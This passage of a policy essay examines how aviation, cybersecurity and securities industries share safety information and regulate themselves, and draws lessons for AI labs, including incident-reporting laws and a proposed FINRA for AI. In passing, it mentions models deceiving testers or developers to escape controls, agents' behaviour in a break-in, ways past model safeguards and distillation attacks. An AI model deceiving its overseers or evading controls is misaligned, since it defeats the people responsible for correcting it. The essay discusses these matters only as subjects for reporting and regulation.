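The airlines' internal programs protect employees differently. Under the Aviation Safety Action Program, an airline employee reports a mistake to both the employer and the FAA, which agree not to punish it in most cases. Because the FAA enforces the rules and sees these reports, employees have to trust its promise. The advantage is that detailed reports quickly reach someone who can act on them. In 2017 an airline crew landed on a taxiway at an airport with no control tower. They reported it and spoke freely to the FAA, according to the FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018). A flooded electrical box had put out the runway lights, so the crew could see only the taxiway lights. An inspector who knew only where the aircraft had landed might have blamed the crew and missed the electrical fault, which could have led another crew to make the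 same mistake.

Such promises can be abused. The Transportation Department's inspector general criticized the FAA for not making clear which incidents the program excluded, and urged it to tell employees that the program was not an amnesty, according to AVweb's *Report Critiques FAA Oversight Of Aviation Safety Action Program*. The FAA also had no central database of the reports, so it could not look for trends across airlines.

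Since 2007 the FAA and the airlines have pooled much of this material in a program called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS). It combines employees' reports with data from aircraft and other sources. By 2018 its members operated 99 percent of American airline flights. An airline may dismiss a single odd warning during an approach, but an analyst who sees the same warning at 20 airlines can suspect the equipment.

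This happened with the alarms that warn pilots they are flying too close to the ground. Employees' reports showed that the alarms sometimes went off when nothing was wrong, and that pilots were starting to ignore them. Analysts found the cause of the false alarms. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), in which the FAA and the industry plan safety measures together, then developed two fixes, and reports of false alarms fell.

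The FAA and the industry founded the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) in 1997. A White House commission had just called for an 80 percent cut in accidents within ten years, following the crashes of TWA 800 and ValuJet 592, according to AVweb's *Some Say FAA Safety Goals Achieved*. CAST's members look for the causes of past and possible accidents, choose measures to address them and ask airlines to adopt these measures voluntarily. More than 100 had been adopted by 2018. An airline may decline a measure, but FAA inspectors check that it has considered the risk and can monitor it more closely if it hasn't.

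The FAA reports that the risk of dying on a commercial flight in the United States fell 83 percent between 1998 and 2008. The MIT statistician Arnold Barnett (2019) found in *How Safe Is It To Fly?* that the chance of dying on a random American airline flight fell 95 percent, from 1 in 2.9 million in 1994–1996 to 1 in 56.1 million in 2007–2015.

The FAA credits new aircraft and regulations as well as CAST for this improvement. Flying was also getting safer long before 1997. Barnett shows that the risk in rich countries had roughly halved every decade since the 1960s, and MIT News' *Study* reports a similar pace for the whole world. On that trend alone, American airlines would have cut their risk by half in ten years. They cut it to 17 percent of the starting level, about a third of what the trend predicted. That gap is a better guide to what CAST could have achieved than the full 83 percent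 drop, although the trend might have slowed without new efforts, since each halving gets harder.

The baseline also makes the result look better. The FAA's target measured improvement against 1994 to 1996, which included both of the crashes that had alarmed the commission. After a few unusually bad years, some improvement would be likely by chance alone.

In a rough comparison, American airlines had a worse safety record than those of other rich countries in the 1990s and from 2000 to 2007, but a better one from 2008 to 2015. Something in the United States may have worked particularly well, and CAST is a good candidate. But all the rich countries' airlines together had only nine fatal crashes in that last period, so one or two more in America could have reversed the ranking. The false ground alarms are more persuasive evidence for pooled data than any of the national totals, because one can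 trace the problem from the reports to the remedy and then to the drop in complaints.

The Transportation Department's inspector general reviewed ASIAS in 2021 and found that the FAA had no robust way to decide which analyses of the data to do first, HSToday reported. FAA inspectors also did not have access to national trends that could have improved their work.

### Close calls over the Potomac

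On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter collided with an American Airlines regional jet that was about to land at Reagan National Airport, across the Potomac River from Washington. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. The helicopter was on a published route that passed below the approach to runway 33. A helicopter flying over the riverbank at the route's maximum altitude of 200 feet would have been only about 75 feet below a landing airplane.

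People and machines had recorded the danger many times. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy (2026) gave Congress the investigators' figures in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*.

| Source | Period | What it recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots' reports to airline programs | February 2020 to October 2024 | 85 reports of close calls between helicopters and airplanes |
| Collision alarms in cockpits | April 2023 to March 2025 | About 15 a month within 10 nautical miles of the airport |
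| The FAA's automated risk system | October 2021 to December 2024 | 390 encounters a month within 1 nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically |
| Radar data on two helicopter routes | January 2018 to February 2025 | 5.6 encounters a month within 500 feet |

The automated system's encounters add up to 15,214, or one for every 62 commercial takeoffs and landings. In 85 of them the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart sideways and less than 200 feet apart vertically, according to KBIA (2025). (The match with the number of pilots' reports is a coincidence.)

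ASIAS had access to the automated encounter data and the collision alarms but did not actively monitor them. The airline that operated the jet took part in ASIAS but did not get the encounter data, and the Army did not take part. Helicopter operators often did not know that they had set off an alarm in another aircraft. One operator changed its procedures as soon as it found out.

The FAA's Air Traffic Organization, which runs air traffic control, had the most data. Between June 2022 and May 2025, the automated system sent it 874 reports of possible hazards around the airport, and its reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision. They mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule. A helicopter could pass very close to an airliner without breaking one, because the rules let its pilot promise to see and avoid the other aircraft.

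The airport's tower controllers had known about the danger for years. After a near collision in almost the same place in 2013, a group of them proposed moving or closing that part of the route. They repeated the proposal in later years and, according to Homendy, were never told why their superiors had not adopted it. They also asked the FAA to mark the riskiest places on the helicopter chart as "hotspots". The FAA refused because it used that term only for places on the ground.

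Fear of punishment played some part. Controllers at the tower told investigators that they felt comfortable reporting, and the confidential program for controllers received 520 reports about the airport between 2011 and 2023. But some other staff in the Air Traffic Organization feared retaliation, and one specialist would speak to investigators only after she had retired. Army pilots felt free to raise concerns with their commanders, yet nobody in the brigade filed a hazard report in the year before the accident. Investigators don't know why, but in research on other pilots, common reasons for not reporting include the effort of filing and the belief that nothing will change.

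The main failure came after the reports had arrived. The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* begins its statement of probable cause with the FAA's placement of the helicopter route, its failure to review the data and its failure to act on recommendations. It lists poor data sharing as a contributing factor. The FAA's own order required it to review helicopter routes every year, but the agency could produce no record of reviewing this one. A duty to act does little if nobody checks that the work gets done. In this case, the FAA was responsible for correcting faults in its own routes and methods.

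The NTSB wants the FAA to create a public database of close encounters, using an objective definition, and to promptly notify everyone involved in an encounter. Prompt notification would have alerted the helicopter operators who didn't know about the alarms. A public database may seem to conflict with confidentiality, which the FAA has been trying to strengthen. In its *Notice of Proposed Order Designating U.S. Aviation Safety Team (USAST)* (2025), the FAA proposed to protect what companies submit to a new group that oversees CAST and similar teams, arguing that companies would otherwise be reluctant to share.

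The two aims conflict less than they seem to. Radar records encounters between aircraft whether or not the pilots want it to, so publishing the distance between two aircraft will not prevent future measurements. A pilot's account of why she was there is voluntary, and she may stop giving such accounts if one appears in a newspaper. It therefore makes sense to publish the measurements and protect the accounts. But the FAA's proposal would also keep secret whether a company had adopted a recommended safety measure. That would spare airlines embarrassment but remove a useful source of pressure on those that are slow to adopt such measures.

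### Companies under attack

Pilots can warn one another about a mountain without changing the danger it poses, but computer attackers change their methods when they find out what defenders know. Companies that share information about attacks therefore have to share it quickly and be careful about who receives it.

In 1998 President Clinton encouraged industries such as banking, electricity and telecommunications to set up information sharing and analysis centers. Banks founded theirs in 1999, and many other industries followed. Members of a center report attacks to its analysts, who can remove the victim's name before they warn the other members. The North American electricity industry's center belongs to the organization that enforces the industry's reliability rules. That organization has to keep the center's staff apart from its enforcement staff, or power companies would worry, as pilots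 did in 1975, that their reports could be used to penalize them.

Most centers mark each warning with a label from the Traffic Light Protocol, which British officials devised in the early 2000s. The sender picks a label to show how widely the recipient may share the information.

| Label | Who may see the information |
|---|---|
| Red | Only the individuals who receive it |
| Amber+Strict | People in the recipient's organization who need it |
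| Amber | The same people, and the organization's clients who need it |
| Green | The recipient's wider community, but not the public |
| Clear | Anyone |

These labels let a company share sensitive information without making it public. A bank might send details of a break-in to three analysts under Red, then release the address of the attackers' server under Green so other banks can block it. The labels have no legal force of their own. A recipient who ignores one breaks a promise, and the sender's main remedy is to stop trusting that recipient. This works in a small group that meets often, but less well in a network of hundreds of strangers.

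Even a company that trusts the other members completely may prefer to receive information and give none. The economists Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn analyzed this choice in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (2003). In their model, each of two companies spends money on security to reduce its expected losses from attacks. When one shares what it has learned, the other becomes safer too.

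A simplified version with invented numbers shows what can go wrong. Two companies, A and B, each want 12 units of protection. Each gets one unit of protection for every unit of money it spends and, if the other company shares, half a unit for every unit of money the other spends.

| | A spends | B spends |
|---|---|---|
| Neither shares | 12 | 12 |
| Both share | 8 | 8 |
| Only B shares | 6 | 12 |

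If both share, each is as safe as before and saves 4. But A does better still by withholding its own information, even though sharing it would cost nothing. B then has to buy all its own protection, and A gets half of that larger amount for free. B can reason the same way, and if it does, both are back to spending 12. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn conclude that sharing can benefit everyone but needs some additional incentive to last. In their full model, sharing can leave companies either more or less secure than before, because companies that share also cut their own spending.

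Esther Gal-Or and Anindya Ghose are more optimistic in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (2005). They model two companies that sell competing products to customers who care about security. Each company decides how much to spend on security and how much security information to share, and then sets its price. Sharing is risky because news of a breach may leak and damage the company's reputation. But when both products become more secure, customers value both more highly, and the companies face less pressure to cut prices. In this model, sharing more makes a company want to spend more on security, and vice versa. Sharing is most valuable to large companies and in industries where the products are close substitutes.

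The two models disagree because Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn leave out competition for customers, while Gal-Or and Ghose assume that customers notice security and pay for it. That assumption suits an online bank better than a danger that customers never see. It would probably fail for many of the worst risks from AI, which fall on people who have never bought the product.

### The government's automated feed

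In 2016 the US Department of Homeland Security opened Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) to make sharing information about cyberattacks almost effortless. AIS passes indicators of attacks, such as the address of a hostile server or the fingerprint of a malicious file, between computers without anyone having to write a report. A 2015 law gave participating companies legal protection. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which now runs AIS, mostly advises companies and has little power to punish them.

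The department's inspector general, DHS OIG, found in 2020 that the program had gained participants and indicators early on, but that few participants contributed any indicators. The first economic model would predict this weakness. DHS OIG also found that CISA lacked the staff to offer enough guidance and training. Its later review, covering 2019 and 2020, found more participants but limited progress on quality (DHS OIG, 2022). The information was "not always adequate to identify and mitigate cyber threats", as quoted in Inside Cybersecurity's *DHS Inspector General cites unresolved problems in info-sharing system*. A security team that receives thousands of addresses with no explanation can't easily tell which ones matter, and has little reason to spend time adding its own.

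The program then shrank from 304 participants in 2020 to 135 in 2022, and the number of indicators fell by 93 percent, according to the inspector general's 2024 report, which The Record covered. The inspector general said this happened mainly because CISA had no strategy for recruiting and keeping organizations that supplied data, and because a key federal agency had stopped sharing over unspecified security concerns.

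The damage from a single departure shows how few suppliers the program relied on. The number of indicators recovered from about 1 million in 2023 to more than 10 million in 2024, but DHS OIG's 2025 report traced the increase mainly to one private participant, which accounted for 89 percent. Without it, the total would have been about 1 or 2 million. CISA had still not settled its plans for the program's future.

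### Getting an answer

AIS declined even though it had two features that people usually recommend for such a system: a custodian that did little enforcement and legal protection for the companies that took part. These features removed deterrents to sharing, but busy security teams also need a reason to contribute.

Pilots have several reasons to report. The FAA's waiver of penalties benefits them personally and goes only to those who report to NASA, which solves the free-rider problem in Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn's model. A pilot may also get a call from an expert who has read her account, and later she may see a corrected chart or read about a similar mistake in NASA's newsletter. Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) sent its cyberthreat indicators to everyone who joined, whether or not they contributed. An industry body could reward reporting by sending urgent warnings to everyone but giving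 its detailed studies only to members that contribute.

Feedback can keep people filing reports for decades while the danger they describe remains. Controllers at Reagan National kept filing reports and making proposals for years, but the helicopter route stayed where it was. CAST handles this best of the channels described here, because an FAA inspector can ask an airline what it did about a known risk. An industry body has no government inspectors, but it could send each serious warning to a named executive and require a written answer by a fixed deadline. It could also report the number of unanswered warnings to someone outside the company concerned, since the company may well have to admit a mistake.

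Simpson and colleagues draw four of their eight lessons for AI bodies from aviation, but parts of NASA's method would be difficult to copy. NASA takes reports directly from individuals, who may want to reveal things their employers would rather not. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement covers sharing between companies, so it depends on what each company's managers decide to pass on. An AI body could also take reports from employees, but it would have trouble hiding where they came from. American aviation has many thousands of pilots, and a report about a missed altitude could have come from almost any of them. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a few technical details might identify the company or even the team. A custodian could wait until a second company reported the same weakness and then describe the two reports together. That would be reasonable for a slow problem,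 but not for a weakness attackers had already begun to use.

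## Government authority, legal protection and the threat of regulation

INPO warned the owner of Peach Bottom for more than two years, but the company's leaders left only after the NRC had shut the plant. An industry body often needs this kind of help from government, which can give it in three ways. Government can let the body punish firms that would otherwise resign, protect rivals who cooperate on safety from the laws against collusion, and threaten to regulate the industry directly, which gives firms a reason to make their own arrangements work. A body may get one kind of help without the others.

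### Power to punish

In 1938 Congress passed the Maloney Act, which let dealers who traded securities outside the stock exchanges form associations and police one another. They founded the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), which became FINRA in 2007 when it took over the arm of the New York Stock Exchange that regulated brokers. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises FINRA. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, wanted the exchanges to take the lead in policing themselves while the government kept a shotgun "behind the door, loaded, well oiled, cleaned, ready for use". According to a Cato Institute essay that quotes Douglas and discusses whether to copy FINRA for AI, the Maloney Act applied the same idea to the dealers.

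Thomas (2026) explains in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that a brokerage firm and its registered staff must join FINRA to trade securities. By contrast, a company that wants to sell shares to the public can choose between stock exchanges with different rules. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, and the industry funds its $1.3 billion budget, which is almost as large as the SEC's. FINRA examines, investigates and fines firms, makes them repay customers and can bar them from the business. A firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

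The SEC also controls FINRA's rules. Minor changes take effect as soon as FINRA publishes them, but the SEC can reverse them within 60 days. A full revision first needs public comment and the SEC's approval, which often takes a few months. The SEC can rewrite the rules itself, though it rarely does.

Compulsory membership makes B, what a firm loses if expelled, as large as the firm's whole business. In the invented industry of ten firms, each one gained 7 by cheating. If a firm's business is worth 500, a 1.4 percent chance of being caught and expelled cancels that gain. A broker can't resign to avoid a fine, as a chemical company could, without giving up work as a broker.

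FINRA seldom expels firms. According to its *Key Statistics*, it expelled 19 firms and barred individuals 1,102 times between 2020 and 2024. In 2024 it filed 730 new disciplinary actions, ordered $75.6 million in fines and surrendered profits, and made firms return another $24 million to customers.

The best available count for 2025 comes from the law firm Eversheds Sutherland, whose totals are lower because it uses FINRA's published cases. It found 431 disciplinary actions, 22 percent fewer than the year before, but fines, repayments and surrendered profits together rose 77 percent to $154 million, ThinkAdvisor (2026) reported. Fines alone came to $75 million, including a single $26 million penalty against the trading company Robinhood. Without that penalty, fines would have fallen from the year before, according to Chief Investment Officer's *FINRA Enforcement Cases Fell in 2025, While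 Settlement Volume Rose*.

A body with legal power may still decline to use it against the members who run it. In the early 1990s, dealers on the Nasdaq market, which NASD owned, quoted prices in eighths of a dollar but almost never used the odd eighths for many popular shares. The gap between a dealer's buying and selling prices, from which dealers earn their profit, therefore rarely fell below a quarter of a dollar. The economists William Christie and Paul Schultz noticed the pattern in ordinary price data and made it public in 1994.

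In 1996 the SEC reported that NASD had failed to oversee Nasdaq and to enforce its own rules and federal law. NASD had the legal authority it needed to investigate Nasdaq's dealers, but it had not properly looked into what the SEC called "an anticompetitive pricing convention" among them. Part of the report concerns the dealers' "undue influence" over regulation.

The SEC responded by requiring more public seats on the governing board. FINRA's board now has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. But the reforms did not settle the matter quickly. Nine years after the 1996 report, the SEC published another criticizing NASD's oversight of Nasdaq.

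The two economists could catch the dealers because anyone could buy the price data. Outsiders have no comparable data on AI companies' internal safety tests. An AI regulator that favored its largest members would be harder to catch than NASD was, unless it had to publish its results or let its supervisor see everything.

### Permission to cooperate

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a victim who wins in court can collect three times its losses. Suppose three AI companies agree that none will release a new model until all have finished the same month of tests. Their customers wait a month longer, and no company has to fear that a rival will release first. Even if the companies are thinking only of safety, a court could treat this as an agreement to restrict supply.

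A safety motive is a weak defense in an antitrust case. In 1978 the National Society of Professional Engineers told the Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because low prices led to unsafe structures. The Court rejected the argument. Companies may try to show that an agreement improves competition, for example by giving buyers reliable information. But they can't argue that competition itself is the danger, which is close to what many people in AI believe about the race between the labs.

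The law professor Aram Gavoor calls antitrust "the central limiting doctrine" for industry self-regulation in *Governing AI Without Agencies*. Antitrust law affects agreements on release dates, as well as how an industry body expels firms, who speaks in its name and how it votes.

Expulsion can amount to an illegal boycott. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange ordered its members to cut their private telephone wires to a Dallas securities dealer and would not tell him why. The Supreme Court ruled that the exchange's legal power over its members did not excuse it for acting without notice or a hearing. An AI body should therefore tell a developer what it has done wrong and let it respond before expelling it.

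The American Society of Mechanical Engineers wrote a widely used safety code for boilers. An executive from a company that made boiler safety devices volunteered on one of its committees and helped arrange a letter, on the society's stationery, suggesting that a competitor's device was unsafe. In *ASME v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held the society liable even though it had not approved the scheme. An AI consortium that lets one lab's staff judge another lab's model may likewise be liable for what they do.

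In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, had recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against approving plastic conduit. They argued that this was only a form of lobbying, because many governments adopt the association's electrical code as law, but the Supreme Court disagreed. AI companies that pack a standards committee can't expect antitrust immunity just because a government is likely to copy the standard.

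In 2004, Congress gave standards bodies some protection from antitrust suits. A court must weigh a standard's benefits against any harm to competition, rather than condemn it automatically. A body that has notified the antitrust authorities of its work owes a successful plaintiff only the actual loss. To qualify, a body must be open, balance the different interests and offer an appeal. The law does not protect the companies that take part, but an older law gives companies similar protection for joint research, which might cover several labs developing a safety test together.

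### The 2015 cyber-sharing act

Cybersecurity companies have much stronger protection. According to Lawfare, before 2015 company lawyers in almost every industry warned against sharing information about attacks because of antitrust and other legal risks, and these fears held companies back even where the risk was not real. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission tried to calm these fears by announcing that properly designed sharing was unlikely to break antitrust law. Congress went further by passing the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015.

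The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) explains that the act lets private companies share information about cyber threats with one another and with the government. They must remove personal details first. In return, they get immunity from antitrust claims and other lawsuits over the sharing, and the information is exempt from public-records requests.

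Congress wrote the act to expire after ten years, and it lapsed at the end of September 2025. Congress revived it on November 12, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). It lapsed again for a few days at the end of January 2026, and Congress then extended it to September 30, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015*. Congress later extended the act to December 11, 2026. These short renewals have been part of temporary spending bills, and Congress had not passed the next one by November 30, according to *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026).

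Most of those involved want a long renewal of the information-sharing law. The Trump administration has asked for one, 35 business groups wrote to Congress to support it, and the House put a ten-year extension into its annual defense bill (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). The Senate's version of the bill does not include one. Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, will not accept a long renewal without an amendment to stop federal officials from pressing social media companies to remove speech. The committee's senior Democrat accused him of confusing the act with the federal cybersecurity agency, which is also called CISA (Roll Call, 2026, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*).

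When the legal protection lapsed for six weeks in 2025, sharing slowed but did not collapse, according to CNAS's *The Case for Long-Term CISA 2015 Reauthorization* (2026). The security chief of the health industry's sharing center noticed that companies had become less willing to tell the government about threats, and a software trade group said that its members were consulting lawyers more often. Michael Daniel, who runs the Cyber Threat Alliance, a sharing group for security companies, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change", but he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organizations that had not yet started sharing.

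All these people wanted the act renewed, and nobody appears to have measured the drop. But Daniel's observation is plausible and matters for AI. Companies that have exchanged warnings for years know one another and may keep doing so through a short lapse, especially if they expect Congress to restore the protection. Members of a new AI body would not yet have that habit or trust, so their lawyers would have more influence over what they shared.

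The act also covers only part of what such a body would want to exchange. It protects information about attacks on computer systems, including security flaws and ways of getting past security controls. The Congressional Research Service notes that the act does not specifically address AI. Daniel thinks its definitions could extend to much of what AI companies need, but he would like Congress to add threats such as distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers.

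The table gives a reasonable reading of the laws, which courts have not settled for AI.

| What AI companies might exchange or agree on | 2015 cyber-sharing act | Laws on standards and joint research |
|---|---|---|
| The address of a server that attackers are using | Covered | Not relevant |
| A software flaw that a model has discovered | Covered | Not relevant |
| A way past a model's safeguards against hacking | Probably covered | Not relevant |
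| Signs of a distillation attack | Unclear | Not relevant |
| Evidence that a model can help make a biological weapon | Not covered | Partly, if it comes from joint research |
| Evidence that a model deceives its testers | Not covered | Partly, if it comes from joint research |
| A common safety test | Not covered | Covered in part |
| An agreement to delay a release | Not covered | Not covered |

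The last row is the clearest, because the act expressly does not permit boycotts or exchanges of information about "future competitive planning", and a release date is among the most useful facts a competitor can have. The gap on biological weapons is less alarming than it looks, because a company may usually warn a rival about a danger without breaking antitrust law. The act removes the doubt about legality that had stopped companies from sharing information before 2015.

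AI companies can reduce the legal doubt without new legislation. They can ask the Justice Department to say in writing whether it would challenge a particular scheme, though its answer would not stop a private lawsuit. They can also leave release decisions to each company. If a body publishes a test and each member decides separately to hold back any model that fails it, the members run much less legal risk than if they agree on a release date. But this also leaves a company under pressure free to release a model that failed.

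### The threat of a law

City Journal quotes Gavoor as writing that companies govern themselves "in part to stave off federal or state intervention". If he is right, self-regulation should weaken when the threat of intervention recedes.

In 2000, when the Federal Trade Commission was asking Congress for a privacy law, the main companies that placed advertisements on websites formed the Network Advertising Initiative and agreed to privacy rules. The next year a new chairman dropped the request. Robert Gellman and Pam Dixon, in *Many Failures* (2011), a history of privacy self-regulation, recount that the group shrank from about a dozen members to two within a few years, then grew again once the Commission returned to the subject later in the decade. Many advertising companies went bankrupt or merged in the dot-com crash during the same period, which must explain some of the decline, but the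 crash doesn't explain the later growth as well.

Statistical evidence also suggests that the threat of regulation leads companies to pollute less. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) compared toxic releases across American states, using membership in conservation groups as a sign of how likely new regulation was. Releases fell faster in states with higher membership. Those states may also differ in other ways, such as how closely neighbors watch factories, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the threat.

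In the invented industry of ten firms, the threat of a law costing each firm 12 could keep eight of them complying, but only because each was certain that its own defection would bring the law. If each instead puts the chance at q, complying is worth 3, as before, plus 12q. That covers the cost of 10 only when q is at least 7/12, or about 58 percent. Below that level all eight have a reason to stop complying, so the arrangement can collapse suddenly if an election or a change of chairman lowers q.

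Firms also have little reason to comply if they can't prevent the law. If self-regulation cuts the chance of a law from 90 percent to 40 percent, the risk falls by only 50 percentage points. Complying is then worth 3 plus 6, or 9, which is less than it costs. A threat works best when legislators make the law likely without self-regulation and make clear what would satisfy them.

However, threats can also make self-regulation less reliable. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examines American factories that had committed to policing their own compliance with environmental law. Factories were more likely to follow through if regulators closely watched them and their competitors. They were less likely to if they had committed under an explicit threat of punishment, and those with a poor compliance record were the least reliable. A threat of legislation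 may therefore be enough to get an AI body started, but someone will have to keep monitoring it.

Critics of self-regulation worry that it is too effective at helping companies avoid law. Fathom's *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance* warns that it can weaken political support for binding rules by "creating the appearance of accountability without its substance". Some supporters recommend self-regulation for a similar reason. City Journal urges technology executives to study Gavoor's plan because it is "as close to a get-out-of-jail-free card" as politics allows.

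Both sides describe the same bargain, in which an industry does enough to make a law seem unnecessary. Whether the public gains depends on how well it can see what the industry has done. Legislators with access to members' emissions figures would have had good reason to doubt that Responsible Care was cutting pollution, while those who relied on its advertisements might have dropped a useful law in exchange for very little.

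### What AI companies must already report

By late 2026, some AI companies had to tell governments about certain accidents, whatever their industry bodies decided. The main American law is California's Senate Bill 53. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes it as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving public bodies the means to verify their claims. New York and Illinois have passed or adopted similar frameworks.

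| Rule | Who must report | What | To whom and how fast | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations | "Critical safety incidents", such as a loss of control that injures someone | State Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days; a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation, for developers with revenue above $500 million |
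| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Safety incidents | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ calculations | Serious incidents and possible remedies | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities, "without undue delay" | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
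| EU code of practice | Companies that sign it | The same incidents, in more detail | The AI Office, within 2 days for disrupted critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm | None of its own |

Companies sign the European code voluntarily, but it gives them a recognized way to show that they comply with the act.

These duties mostly begin after something has gone wrong. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical incident only if it leads to death or injury. A developer must also report a model that deceives the developer to escape its controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and clearly raises the risk of a catastrophe. But evidence that a model could help someone make a weapon does not count as an incident. The largest developers do have to send California a summary, normally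 every three months, of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

California's rules would cover OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, which injured nobody, only if the agents' behavior fitted the clause on deception. Under the European code, companies should report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, which seems to fit better. But the EU AI Act exempts research and testing on models before they go on the market, so a company could argue that the duty did not apply. The laws may therefore not require companies to report a near miss that most safety bodies would want to hear about at once.

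Fines can be much larger in Europe than in California. A fine of $1 million is 0.2 percent of revenue for the smallest company that California can fine, and a much smaller share for the leading labs. For a company with €20 billion in revenue, the European maximum is €600 million. In the compliance condition, S is therefore large enough in Europe to affect a decision about an expensive safety measure. In California, the fine is less of a threat to a company than publicity or a report from an employee, since SB 53 protects some whistleblowers.

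The reports go to governments, not to other developers. The Congressional Research Service contrasts two American cybersecurity laws. One will require certain companies to tell the government about attacks on them, while the 2015 act lets companies exchange warnings continually and in all directions so that others can prevent further attacks. AI has several reporting laws but no equivalent of the 2015 act for dangers outside cybersecurity. California plans to publish anonymous summaries once a year, which is too slow for warnings that other labs need within days.

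Britain has no reporting law for frontier AI. Its AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with the companies. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) points out that such cooperation can't guarantee that companies will disclose incidents or act when the institute disagrees with them about a model.

### Should Congress create a FINRA for AI?

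In April 2026, Mark Thomas, then a Harvard law student, proposed that Congress regulate AI developers the way it had regulated brokers. Every developer above a certain size would have to join a single self-regulator, supervised by a new federal agency. If a lab's model scored above a fixed threshold on a test of whether it could help make a biological weapon, for example, the lab would have to run further tests and improve its safeguards before release. If the lab released the model anyway, the self-regulator could suspend the model and fine the lab. If the self-regulator did nothing, the agency could go to court.

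The best argument for the plan is that membership would be compulsory. If every lab has to wait for the same tests, each loses far fewer customers to the delay, and because Congress would have approved the arrangement, the labs would not risk an antitrust claim. A private body could also pay for the necessary staff. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026), a fuller version of the plan published in July, puts the cost of a good AI engineer at about $1 million a year. Congress could in theory let a government agency pay that, but Thomas doubts it ever would.

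In April, Thomas proposed a board with a seat for each member firm, plus independent directors. By July he wanted members to elect the industry's directors, and wanted the independent directors to outnumber them by two or three. He had reason to worry about capture, since there would be perhaps a dozen members, all powerful. He also proposed charging the fees to companies that supply computing power, so that no developer could threaten to withhold its share of the budget.

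Thomas expects an industry body, left alone, to write one acceptable set of rules and then stop. He therefore thinks the supervising agency should be able to demand a rule on a given subject by a deadline and write its own if the answer is inadequate. The federal regulator of the electricity grid can demand a rule from the grid's self-regulator but cannot impose consequences if the response is poor, while the SEC can change rules as it likes. Thomas would combine the two powers, so that the industry body faces a specific threat of regulation with a deadline instead of a general one.

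Opponents object to putting so much public power in private hands. The *Washington Examiner* had called self-regulators an "administrative state inside the administrative state", but in *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) it concluded that a self-regulator might be the best available option for AI. The Constitution also limits how much power over companies Congress can give to a private group. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, a federal appeals court concluded at an early stage of the lawsuit that FINRA probably could not use a fast-track procedure to expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the case.

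The Cato Institute argues that a private body under loose government supervision can decide whether a company survives, while close supervision brings back the approvals, appeals and delays that the body was meant to avoid. Securities regulation drifted toward close supervision, most sharply after Congress gave the SEC more power over the self-regulators in 1975. Cato expects a self-regulator for AI to become a federal agency in effect, as those bodies did.

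Its alternative is for private organizations to specialize in cybersecurity, biology or some other danger, each under the agency that already deals with the subject. They would write tests and audit models, but only the government could block a release or punish a company. This would answer much of the constitutional objection. Dividing the work by subject suits general-purpose models less well, because the same model may need approval for both its biological and its hacking abilities. If the evaluators compete for customers, labs may also look for the most lenient one. Cato acknowledges this danger and hopes to limit it with common minimum standards.

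The drift towards federal control is a less serious objection than Cato suggests. The SEC gained power over the self-regulators partly because they had left gaps, and FINRA still does most of the daily work of examining firms and bringing cases. A safety body that gradually became more like a government agency might disappoint its founders without making the public less safe. Slowness would be a bigger problem, because FINRA takes a few months to make a major rule change, and AI companies may release another generation of models in that time. Thomas would let the body update its tests immediately and have the agency review them afterwards. That should help with routine changes, but not with a dispute over whether to block a model.

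FINRA's power to punish would be the hardest part of its model to transfer to AI. FINRA can expel four firms in a year because thousands of others remain to take their customers. An AI body might have only a dozen members, some of them suppliers to the armed forces. Few people would believe a threat to close one of them, so the penalties would have to be smaller and quicker. Thomas suggests that the body require extra tests for a borderline model and monitor repeat offenders more strictly, while the agency handles large fines and suspensions. A delay of a few weeks could be an effective penalty when companies are racing each other, if the body could impose it on a company that everyone needed.

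Thomas thinks the plan can pass because companies want a federal law that overrides the states' AI rules and safety advocates want rules that are enforced. If Congress made that trade, it might abolish the reporting duties in California and New York before the new body had shown that it could do better.

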